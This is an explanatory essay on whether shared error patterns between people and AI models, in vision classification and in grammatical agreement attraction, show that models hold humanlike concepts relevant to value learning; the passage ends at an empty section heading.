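# Shared error patterns as evidence that a model's concepts match human concepts

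## Why a shared mistake might say more than a shared success

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, learn from examples. Nobody writes down for them what counts as a cat, a lie or a fair share, so nobody knows in advance how a network will sort the cases it is given. Whether it sorts them as people do is a question about its concepts. A concept here is an internal way of grouping cases that a person or a model uses to judge them and to generalize to new ones.

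The question matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Many alignment proposals depend on value learning, which means inferring what people want or approve of from their behavior, judgments or words. Suppose a system learns from a thousand human verdicts on broken promises. If it groups promises roughly as people do, it has a fair chance of judging the next one as people would. If it relies on some other feature that happened to fit all thousand verdicts, it may get the next one badly wrong, and its accuracy on the first thousand would not have revealed the problem.

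One proposed way to check whether a model's concepts match human concepts is to look at its mistakes. Language models have trouble with some of the same sentences as people, accept some of the same bad arguments and show some of the same lopsided moral preferences. A shared error is a mistake that people and a model both make on the same item or under the same condition, more often than their accuracies alone predict. Two test-takers who each miss half the questions will both miss about a quarter of them by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Some writers on alignment take shared errors as evidence that models divide up the world as people do, and so have concepts from which a system could learn human values, while others think the errors show very little.

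### From a common mistake to a common concept

When deciding which animals are fish, a zoologist sorts them by descent, while a small child may sort them by body shape. Both give the right answers for trout and horses, as does someone who checks only for scales, so a model's right answers on these animals don't show which method it uses. But the child says that a whale is a fish. If a model says so too, it isn't sorting by descent or by scales, because either method would have given the right answer.

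Training and experience push every system towards right answers, so many ways of grouping cases produce them. Fewer produce the same wrong answer on the same item. A shared error therefore rules out more of the possible groupings than a shared success does, and if the human grouping is among those left, it becomes more likely to be the one the model uses. Alignment researchers want to infer further that a model that groups cases as people do should also extend a human value to new cases roughly as people would.

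Biologists have long had a version of this problem. Darwin thought that similarities between species are evidence of common ancestry, but that useful similarities are almost worthless as evidence, since unrelated lineages can each arrive at them. Whales and fishes both have streamlined bodies because both swim. Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, worked out when Darwin was right. They start from the law of likelihood, on which an observation favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For two species with a very recent common ancestor, the ratio in favor of common ancestry is about $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a species has the trait at all. A trait with $p = 0.9$ gives a ratio of 1.1, which is hardly evidence. A trait with $p = 0.05$ gives 20. The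 further back the ancestor lies, the weaker the evidence gets:

$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the ancestor and $r$ is the rate at which the trait changes. In the model of directional selection, harmful shared traits are better evidence of common ancestry than neutral ones, and neutral ones are better than useful ones. A wrong answer on a test corresponds to a harmful trait.

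The analogy has two limits. First, a trait's usefulness is only a rough guide to how probable the trait is. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code for the same purpose, and biologists still count it as strong evidence of common ancestry. Similarly, a right answer that little besides human thinking would produce could be better evidence than a common mistake. Second, and more seriously, a rare similarity is evidence of a common *source*, and a language model has an obvious one in the human text it learned from.

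In *Catching Cheating Students*, Levitt and Lin (2015) studied a multiple-choice midterm in a science course with 242 students. Pairs who sat side by side had 1.1 extra wrong answers in common, compared with an average of 2.34 shared wrong answers for all pairs. They also had 1.2 extra right answers in common, but shared wrong answers were much better for identifying suspicious pairs. Neighbors were about 62 times as likely as a random pair to be in the top 0.1% for unexpected matching errors.

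Neighbors might have made matching errors on the midterm because friends sit together and also study together. To check, the organizers of the final exam let students choose seats, recorded the choices, and then reshuffled everyone at random before the test began. If studying together explained the matching errors, students who had chosen adjacent seats should still have shared an excess of wrong answers. They didn't, so the matching errors on the midterm came from copying. A student who copies a wrong answer may not share the misunderstanding behind it.

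### The argument in numbers

To calculate this with Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The figures below are invented for illustration. A model answers a hard question with several wrong answers and chooses the wrong answer that people often choose.

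| Hypothesis about the model | Before | Chance of this error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike concepts | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Different concepts, equal accuracy | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Copied errors | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

"Equal accuracy" means that a right answer is equally likely under all three hypotheses, say with probability 0.3, so a right answer would have left the probability of each hypothesis at one third. The error lowers the probability of "different concepts" from one in three to one in twenty-five.

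Shared errors that are equally likely under humanlike concepts and copying can't distinguish the two hypotheses, however many we collect. After a second independent error of this kind, each hypothesis has a probability just under 0.5. To tell them apart, we need a question where the human error is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the next question has no counterpart anywhere in human writing, so the probability of the human error is only 0.1 under copying but still 0.6 under humanlike concepts. If the model makes that error, the probability of humanlike concepts rises to about 0.85 and that of copying falls to 0.14.

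The result also depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a model with different concepts would make the same error. Some questions have a single tempting wrong answer that nearly any system would give. If that probability is 0.5 instead, the first shared mistake leaves the probabilities of the three hypotheses at 0.35, 0.29 and 0.35, close to where they began.

### Rival explanations

A model may reproduce human errors because it copies them from its training text. Researchers can test this explanation with new items, or with familiar items reworded so that a remembered answer no longer fits. They can also look inside the model for the process that produces the error.

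Copying human errors and sharing human concepts can overlap, though. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) argues that human communities have encoded much of the conceptual structure of their world into their languages, and that language models have begun to pick up the same structure. If so, a model could acquire human concepts by learning from human text. Copying is then a rival explanation only if the model makes the errors without grouping cases in the way that leads people to make them.

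On the shared-difficulty account, some items are hard for any system, so errors coincide even without shared concepts. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that people and three advanced models that handle both images and text made similar kinds of errors when choosing demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that", and attributes the similarity to the demands of the task. One way to test this kind of explanation is to give the same items to a system whose concepts plainly differ from ours, such as a crude statistical baseline. If it fails in the same way, the errors come from the difficulty of the items rather than from shared concepts.

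It also helps to compare which wrong answers people and models give, not only how many. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, tests whether people and models can work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Both sometimes miss irony in its longer dialogues, but in Chinese about 76 percent of the errors by eight models were literal readings, against 15 percent of the errors by people. In English the gap was much smaller, 54 percent to 45. Counting errors alone would not show these differences. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* similarly objects to the reply that everyone errs, because it is more useful to ask which errors they make and in what patterns.

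The remaining possibility is a measurement artifact, a match or mismatch that comes from the wording, answer format or statistics of the test. Psychologists who study infants and animals regularly face this problem, so they distinguish competence, what a system represents, from performance, what it does on a test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. They know that objects need support, but their poor motor control hides this competence when they handle toys.

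*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machine vision. In one case, an image classifier confidently labels patterns that look meaningless to people as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". These labels seem less unhuman given that the classifier has to pick from a fixed list, with no option for a picture that shows nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people agreed with the machine's labels more often than expected by chance.

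The result makes the original mismatch look superficial, as Firestone argues, but it also shows that a forced choice can make two parties agree even if neither saw a crossword puzzle. If a match disappears when the answer format changes, it probably never reflected shared concepts.

Some differences between people and networks remain under a fairer test. Nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even though the images were simple and there were only two possible answers. On one version of the problem, the best network was still near chance after a million training examples, while people needed six. Firestone is willing to call that a deep difference, at least for networks of that design.

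Human data can also produce artifacts. People may answer carelessly, or have a chatbot answer for them, which would make the match with models spurious. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, checked for both. When participants saw the questions a second time, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.60 with their accuracy the first time, which is moderate and higher than random guessing would produce. A statistical test on 142 participants found no sign of a separate cluster whose answers looked suspiciously like a model's.

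### What the errors might show

Arguments from shared errors often conflate three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that the model predicts human answers. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call large language models arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. Shared errors directly support this kind of claim, even if the model is only copying people, because copying people is a good way to predict their answers.

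A stronger claim is that the model *represents* things as people do. This is a claim about competence, and it is justified only if we can rule out copying, shared difficulty and measurement artifacts as explanations for the match. Value learning needs something close to this kind of representation, because a system that only predicts human judgments in familiar cases may have no reliable way to extend them to new ones.

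The claim that the model is motivated by what people value is stronger still. A con artist may understand exactly what a victim cares about without sharing the concern. Test errors are indirect evidence about this claim, because they show only what the model could care about.

### The dispute among alignment writers

The LessWrong post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* makes a bold argument that human-like biases in AI are evidence of human-like minds. It disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will probably cause human extinction. According to the post, one of his premises is that human minds occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds, so an AI's mind will almost certainly fall outside that part.

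Jacob answers with distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate others using their inputs and outputs. He argues that training a language model on the internet partly distills human minds. He says this view predicted in advance that such models would share human biases and limitations, such as trouble multiplying numbers and susceptibility to flattery and priming. He thinks this defeats the argument that AI will be misaligned by default, but concedes that it does not strongly imply that AI will be aligned by default.

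The shared biases add less to Jacob's case than they seem to. He says the distillation argument should already make us strongly expect humanlike minds before we look at the specific evidence. In the table's terms, he is raising the starting probability of humanlike concepts, and whether that is justified depends on how much of a mind can be determined from its written output. One commenter objected that human thoughts are among the causes of some internet text, so modeling them is one way to predict the text, but certainly not the only way. Another compared language models to a realistic painted statue that looks human, warts included, until someone scratches the paint, and pointed to bizarre model behavior that resembles nothing in people.

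*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post online by May 2023, makes the general argument that being able to predict a process well does not imply any resemblance to it. A programmer can work out what a Python program will print without doing anything like what the computer's processor does. The post attributes language models' human-looking errors to the models performing about as well as a person who is not concentrating, and to some prediction tasks having no clear right answer. It adds that the many ways to arrive at a wrong answer need not be similar.

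That last remark has force only where many different ways of going wrong lead to the same wrong answer, as in the shared-difficulty account. Whether they do will vary from one item to the next. Where they lead to many different wrong answers, two unrelated systems should rarely give the same one, so a shared error is informative.

It is also not always clear that people make the errors that look human. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* described a Python session in which the variables a and b hold 3 and 5 and then swap values. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 predicted that a divided by b would be 1.0, but the right answer is about 1.67. The commenter thought this was an understandable mistake that an inattentive person might make. But the comment includes no answers from people, and someone who forgot the swap would have said 0.6.

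A commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* pointed out two possible reasons why models make the mistakes of inattentive humans. Models may have learned these mistakes from human output, or they might be doing the same sort of thing as a brain making a snap judgment, in which case the errors should match even without human output. To test this, the commenter proposed generating a complex but partly predictable stream of data, playing it to a person as sound and feeding it to an untrained model as symbols. Both would learn from the first part of the stream, and the test would be whether the same parts of the rest were hard for both to predict. Any shared errors could not have been copied from human output, because the model would have seen none. The original poster called the idea interesting and potentially informative, but doubted that comparing errors would be convincing without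 investigating the mechanisms that produced them.

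## Measuring whether people and vision models err on the same images

Researchers have compared the errors of people and models most thoroughly in object recognition, where a person or a network names what is in a picture. Every picture has a known right answer, people and networks can choose from the same short list of categories, and an experimenter can blur or repaint a picture until both start making mistakes. Classifiers also learn from labelled photographs, which record far fewer human mistakes than the text used to train language models, so copying is a less obvious explanation for any match.

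### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed what has become the standard measure, error consistency. It is the agreement between two decision makers on which items they get right and wrong, corrected for chance. If one observer is right with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, and their errors fall independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

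$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this expected agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two observers each classify 1,000 images and get 90 percent right, so each makes 100 errors. Their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they share ten errors, each has 90 errors that the other avoided, so they agree on 820 images and kappa is 0. If they share fifty errors, they agree on 900 images and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. If they share all 100, kappa is 1.

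The calculation uses only whether each answer was right. If one observer calls a bear a dog and the other calls it an oven, they count as agreeing.

Rajalingham and colleagues had already compared people, monkeys and networks image by image in 2018, but they first pooled all their participants' answers. Error consistency keeps each person's answers separate, so it also measures how well two people agree, which is the natural standard for judging a model.

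### Ten people and sixteen networks

Geirhos and colleagues took their pictures and most of their human answers from an earlier experiment. Ten people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and then chosen among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, as a bear's outline might be filled with the texture of a clock. The sixteen networks were all convolutional, then the usual design for image classifiers, and had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The comparison also included CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops whose designers had called it the best current model of the primate visual system.

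On the cue-conflict images, the average values of kappa were:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (a network from 2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 (a standard network) | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had done well on the pooled comparison by Rajalingham and colleagues, but here its errors resembled those of ResNet-50 and barely resembled those of people. In all three experiments with altered pictures, networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest agreement for any pair was 0.793, between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Agreement between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings as well. It was higher on silhouettes, where networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also made more humanlike errors.

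The gap on cue-conflict images is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. People named the shape, which counts as the right answer, on about 78 percent of these images, and ResNet-50 did so on 18 percent. So on at least 60 percent of the images, one must be right and the other wrong. With these accuracies, the maximum kappa is about 0.12, and ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half of that. The low value mostly reflects how rarely the network answers by shape. That is a real difference in how it groups pictures, and arguably the important one, but it was already clear from the accuracies alone.

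The paper's result on shape bias needs similar care. Shape bias is the number of answers that name the shape, divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. Four networks, some of which had trained on pictures with altered textures, gave these values:

| Shape bias | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

Networks that rely more on shape therefore err more like people. The argument from shared errors predicts this, since people also rely on shape, and a change in how a network groups pictures goes with a change in its mistakes. But the two columns partly measure the same thing. Both come from cue-conflict images, where a network that answers by shape more often is also right more often, which raises the highest kappa it can reach.

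Later work has also found problems with shape bias as a measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to classify pictures from the cue-conflict set and from a cleaner set of their own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people reached 0.73 on the shapes in the cue-conflict set and 0.29 on the textures. Some of the cue-conflict pictures are illegible, such as a keyboard whose shape can't be seen under the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network recognizes. A network that gets 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 percent and 20 percent right.

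*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that the shape-bias score depends on the background. Removing the conflicting texture around the object, without changing the object's shape, raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on altered textures had.

### Same errors, different algorithms

Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a shared strategy. By a strategy they mean an algorithm, the steps that lead from input to output. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, use different steps to sort a list but always return the same result, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart. Two vision systems could likewise fail on the same images for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues also hold that two systems with a kappa of zero can't be using the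 same strategy.

A low kappa is good evidence that a model uses a different strategy from people only if both make a fair number of errors and have similar accuracies. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one observer makes no errors, kappa is exactly 0 however the other performs. A model that recognized objects just as people do, but never blinked or lost concentration, could therefore get a low kappa because it made too few errors.

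Kappa between two people is also far below 1. Klein and colleagues interpret intermediate values by supposing that a second observer is assigned the first one's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals that fraction. Two people with a kappa of 0.33 therefore behave roughly as if they shared results on a third of the images and answered independently on the rest.

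### How many images a reliable kappa needs

For years researchers published values of kappa without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by resampling. They drew thousands of random samples of images from an existing experiment, allowing repeats within a sample, and recalculated kappa for each to see how much it varied. They also simulated pairs of observers with a known kappa to find out how many images an experiment needs.

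With 400 images, the 95 percent confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines that such experiments are meant to detect. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images, with accuracies around 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. By that standard, the 2020 experiments used too few silhouettes and line drawings, with 160 of each. They used enough cue-conflict images, with 1,280, but the networks' accuracies on those images were far too low.

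They then reanalysed the main successor to the 2020 study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which compared 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered images. The reanalysis supported its main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, but gave less support to its ranking of the networks. The most humanlike network was a version of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, but every network's interval overlapped a neighbor's. The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, which uses these data for part of its score. CLIP came first there too, and any of the top ten could have been second. Much of this literature claims that one network errs slightly more like people than another, but most of these claims have no statistical support.

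### Where newer models stand

The values from 2020 are out of date, and the newer evidence is mixed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) suspected that networks trained on pictures from the web cope with blur and noise because they have already seen many examples of both, so they designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 people, but their kappa with people stayed below about 0.45, about the same range as for older networks. *LAION-C* concludes that networks have become better without becoming more humanlike.

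That may be right, but only one person saw each picture, so the experiment can't measure how much people agree with each other on these distortions, or how far short of that the networks fall.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reused the 2021 images and sorted the distortions by how much each one lowers human accuracy, so that they could compare people and networks at matched levels of difficulty. None of the 31 networks came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with each other. Networks trained on both pictures and text came nearest, and their agreement with people held up under both mild and strong distortion. Convolutional networks agreed with people fairly well under mild distortion, but their kappa with people fell almost to zero under heavy blurring or noise. The study did not include the large commercial models that can discuss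 a picture in conversation.

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026) tested 23 such models and 22 others on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiment. Agreement between people was 0.489. Four commercial models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Athreya and Malladi interpret this as matching the human level, not exceeding it, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 0.489 and the most typical of the ten people scored 0.616 against the whole group. This is still a large change from 2020, and it refutes any general claim that vision models can't match the human level.

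However, of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had a lower kappa with people than people have with each other, typically about 78 percent of it. Athreya and Malladi take this to show that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties. Part of the shortfall could again come from the ceiling on kappa, this time because the models are too accurate. A model that is right on 95 percent of the silhouettes can't have a kappa above about 0.24 with a person who is right on 72 percent. But several of these models were no more accurate than the four leaders and still agreed less with people, so the ceiling can't explain the whole shortfall.

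I would not rely heavily on the exact figures for the four leaders. They are based on eighty images, less than a tenth of the number Klein and colleagues recommend, and scores for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. In 2020, networks already came closer to people on silhouettes than on the other altered pictures. Success on one visual task is also a weak guide to success on another. Model rankings agreed only weakly across the four tasks that Athreya and Malladi used, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62.

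### Images that are hard for everyone

A positive kappa can also come from shared difficulty. Suppose two observers classify 1,000 images, of which 500 are so easy that both always get them right. On the other 500, each is right half the time, independently of the other. Both are then 75 percent accurate, with an expected agreement of 0.625. They agree on all 500 easy images and, by chance, on about 250 of the hard ones, so their observed agreement is 0.75 and kappa is 0.33. Shared difficulty alone can therefore produce the same kappa as two people have on the cue-conflict images.

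Athreya and Malladi show algebraically that kappa always rises with the covariance between a model's success on an image and the share of people who get that image right. They therefore describe it as a measure of whether images that are hard for people are also hard for a model. A silhouette leaves out color, texture and everything inside the outline, and some outlines are ambiguous for anyone, which may account for part of the four leading models' scores.

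Distortions help separate the explanations because they change the difficulty in a controlled way. Xu and colleagues found that under mild distortion, people's errors depend more on the image than on the person, perhaps because the distortion causes everyone to misidentify the same borderline images. Matches between people and models are weakest as evidence of shared concepts at this level. Under stronger distortion, errors depend more on who is looking, so a match is harder to explain by the image alone. Under extreme distortion, people are guessing, so their errors no longer provide a useful comparison with a model's.

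How difficult a picture is also depends on what information a system has learned to use. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one network was right on only 19 percent of the pictures with the strongest vertical-line distortion. After training on pictures with the same distortions, it was right on 90 percent. The distorted pictures therefore still contained the information the network needed, probably in features that people don't use.

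Cue-conflict images test the shared-difficulty account more directly. When the shape and the texture are both legible, the picture supports two different answers, and a system's choice between them depends on how it groups pictures. People named the shape four times as often as ResNet-50 did, while the networks largely failed together. If the images were simply hard, people and networks should have struggled alike.

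Xu and colleagues also took the images that both people and models got wrong and calculated how often they chose the same wrong label, again corrected for chance. When contrast was reduced, people and models often failed on the same images but disagreed on the label, as expected if those images were simply hard for both. With some other mild distortions, several models also came close to the human level of agreement on the wrong label. Some images evidently lead people and models to the same wrong answer, and those errors are better evidence of shared visual features than a high kappa is.

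## Agreement attraction, a grammatical error shared in part

People and models that get the number of an English verb wrong all give the same wrong answer, because they have only two forms to choose from, such as "was" and "were". Researchers therefore compare the kinds of sentence in which people and models make errors, instead of comparing the wrong answers as Xu and colleagues did with pictures.

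"The key to the cabinets were rusty" is ungrammatical because the subject is "key", so the verb should be "was". "The key to the cabinet were rusty" breaks the same rule, but people find it less acceptable than the first sentence and read its verb more slowly. The difference comes from agreement attraction, an error in which a verb agrees in number with a nearby noun instead of its subject. Linguists call the nearby noun the attractor, which is "cabinets" in the first sentence.

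Bock and Miller made the first systematic study of the error in 1991. They played people the beginning of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", and asked them to repeat and finish it. Across studies of this kind, people use a plural verb after about 13 percent of beginnings with a singular subject and a plural attractor. When the subject is plural and the attractor is singular, as in "The keys to the cabinet", they choose the wrong verb only about 3 percent of the time.

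In *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009) studied reading rather than speech. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word of a sentence, and a computer timed the presses. Some sentences began "The musician who the reviewer praise so highly", where the verb should be "praises". Readers spent 399 milliseconds on the word after the verb, compared with 337 when the verb was correct. When the sentence began with "The musicians", the same mistake slowed them by only 10 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from zero. Nearness to the verb can't explain this, because "musicians" is farther from the verb than the real subject, "reviewer".

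A further experiment with 60 people added plural subjects. A plural attractor again reduced the effect of a wrong verb after a singular subject, but the attractor made no detectable difference after a plural subject. A plural attractor also didn't slow readers down when the verb was right. The human pattern therefore includes both attraction in one kind of sentence and little or none in the others.

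### Retrieving the wrong noun

In one theory, the plural of "cabinets" spreads to the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets", so readers store the subject as plural and expect a plural verb. If so, they should have trouble with the correct "was" about as often as they overlook the incorrect "were". They don't, so Wagers and colleagues argue that the error arises later, when the reader reaches the verb and has to find its subject in memory.

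The standard account of that search is cue-based retrieval. People can keep only about one to three items in the focus of attention (Timkey and Linzen, 2023, *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*), so the subject has often dropped out of focus by the time the verb arrives. The word "were" supplies two cues, *subject* and *plural*, and memory compares them with all the stored nouns at once. "Key" matches the first cue and "cabinets" matches the second. Sometimes the reader retrieves "cabinets" and doesn't notice the error. "Cabinet" matches neither cue, so it rarely interferes. With "was", the true subject matches both cues and no other noun matches as well.

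Explaining why attraction is nearly absent after plural subjects requires a further assumption, commonly that singular is the default and has no feature of its own for a cue to match.

If this account is right, the error depends on two categories, subjects and plurals, that each apply to thousands of words. A model that made the error in the same sentences as people might therefore have something like both categories.

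### Earlier networks

In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The network was wrong in less than 1 percent of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, but more often in those with attractors.

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, gave 384 people and a set of recurrent networks the same sentence beginnings. Both made more errors with attractors, especially after singular subjects. But people made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was inside a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than inside a prepositional phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers"). The networks made many more errors with relative clauses, with error rates of 24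 to 30 percent in their worst condition.

Linzen and Leonard traced the difference to a shortcut. The networks behaved as if relative clauses were always short, so they treated the first verb after a few words as the main clause's verb. In "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers", the next verb belongs to "tigers", but the longer the clause, the more the networks tended to match that verb to "lion". On one set of sentences, the networks' errors resembled human errors only because the noun nearest the subject, which misleads people, was also the relative-clause noun that misleads the networks. Rearranging the sentences separated the two explanations.

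Other results were also mixed. *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2020) simulated six human experiments with recurrent networks trained only to predict the next word, and reproduced the main human result in three. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) found a closer match in sentences with one clause nested inside another. People and the network both made more errors when one subject was singular and the other plural, and more errors on the inner verb than the outer one.

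Transformers, the design behind current language models, offered a more direct link to human memory. At each word, each of a transformer's many attention heads forms a query, compares it with a description of every word so far, and draws most heavily on the words that match best. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, pointed out that this closely resembles retrieval by cues. They showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a wrong verb a higher probability when an attractor matches it.

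The resemblance is loose, though, because the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. By this analogy it performs 144 retrievals for every word, while theories of human memory allow one or two. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a network with a single head, and it still reproduced human attraction effects. Such a network could be a reasonable model of human memory, but chatbots don't use single-head networks.

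### Eleven models and eight conditions

Most earlier tests of transformers looked for attraction only where people show it. A match there is weak evidence, because a model that showed attraction everywhere would also pass. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested the whole pattern, including where people don't show attraction, on eleven models from four families. The models had 124 million to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). All were plain next-word predictors, without the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions.

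They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The time people take to read a word rises almost linearly with its surprisal. To convert bits into milliseconds, researchers fit this relation on ordinary sentences, accounting for each word's length, frequency and position, and then apply it to difficult sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses this method for garden-path sentences, which readers parse incorrectly at first. Surprisal has usually predicted much too small a slowdown for these sentences.

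Surprisal from larger models also fits human reading times worse. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) link this partly to names, which large models predict more easily than readers do. Von der Malsburg and Padó therefore tested small and medium-sized models, a choice that favored transformers.

Their sentences came from Wagers and colleagues. In one set, the attractor was in a prepositional phrase, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". In the other, it came before a relative clause, as in the sentences about musicians and reviewers. The subject could be singular or plural, the verb could agree with it or not, and the attractor could match the subject in number or differ from it, giving each set eight conditions. The table shows the average change in the verb's surprisal when the attractor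 differs in number from the subject, calculated from the regression results of von der Malsburg and Padó.

| Subject and verb | Effect on people | Models, prepositional phrase | Models, relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, right verb | None found | −0.1 bits | +0.1 bits |
| Singular, wrong verb | Faster reading | −2.4 bits | −0.9 bits |
| Plural, right verb | None found | 0.0 bits | −0.8 bits |
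| Plural, wrong verb | None found | −0.4 bits | −0.5 bits |

The match is close for prepositional phrases. All eleven models showed attraction after a singular subject with a wrong verb, and a 2.4-bit drop in surprisal makes that verb about five times as probable. Its typical probability still rises only from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 1,300, while the right verb stays near 1 in 45. A model that had to choose between the two would nearly always choose correctly, so the models share people's weaker reaction to the error here but would rarely make the error themselves.

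Part of the match also follows from arithmetic. The right verb is so much more probable than the wrong one that attraction can barely change its surprisal. Even if all the extra probability for "were" came from "was", the surprisal of "was" would rise by only about 0.04 bits. Almost any model that usually gets agreement right would therefore show next to no attraction in these grammatical sentences. The difference between singular and plural subjects doesn't follow from this arithmetic, so it is better evidence of a humanlike pattern.

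Nine of the models showed some attraction when a plural subject had a wrong verb, which Wagers and colleagues had not found in people. This is a minor mismatch at most. The average effect was about 15 percent of the effect after singular subjects. In the human experiment on relative clauses, the main effect was about 50 milliseconds, with a margin of error of about 30, so an effect 15 percent as large, about 8 milliseconds, would have been too small to detect. Linzen and Leonard's participants, who had to choose between "is" and "are", did make attraction errors after plural subjects.

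### The match breaks down in relative clauses

No model reproduced the human pattern in relative clauses. Most showed attraction where people do, although the three XGLM models did not. But for ten of the eleven, a correct verb after a plural subject was also *less* surprising when the other noun was singular, as in "The musician who the reviewers praise". Interference from the wrong noun could only make that verb more surprising. For correct verbs after singular subjects, some models predicted easier reading, some harder and some no change. Von der Malsburg and Padó call the results chaotic and conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

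Some of these stray effects may have little to do with agreement. After plural subjects, a singular first noun lowered the surprisal of the right and wrong verbs by similar amounts, so sentences with two plural nouns may be harder for the models to predict in general. People had slight trouble with these sentences too. Readers in the same experiment answered 91.2 percent of comprehension questions correctly after them, compared with 94.5 percent after the others, but their reading times around the verb showed no matching effect.

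With no attractor, the models still assigned the wrong verb in a relative clause 3.7 bits more surprisal than the right one after a singular subject, and 7.3 bits more after a plural subject. The models can evidently identify the subject, but their errors in doing so don't follow the human pattern.

Von der Malsburg and Padó consider several explanations. The relative clauses used verbs such as "praise", which are harder to predict than "was", so the models' estimates may have been less reliable. In that case larger models should have come closer to people, but the two Gemma-3 models, one of them the largest in the study, deviated most. Models trained on a single language may be more humanlike than multilingual ones, but the results for prepositional phrases did not show this. The two remaining explanations have more general consequences. Transformers may use a different algorithm from people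 for the same prediction task, or they may have copied the errors from their training text.

### Different algorithms

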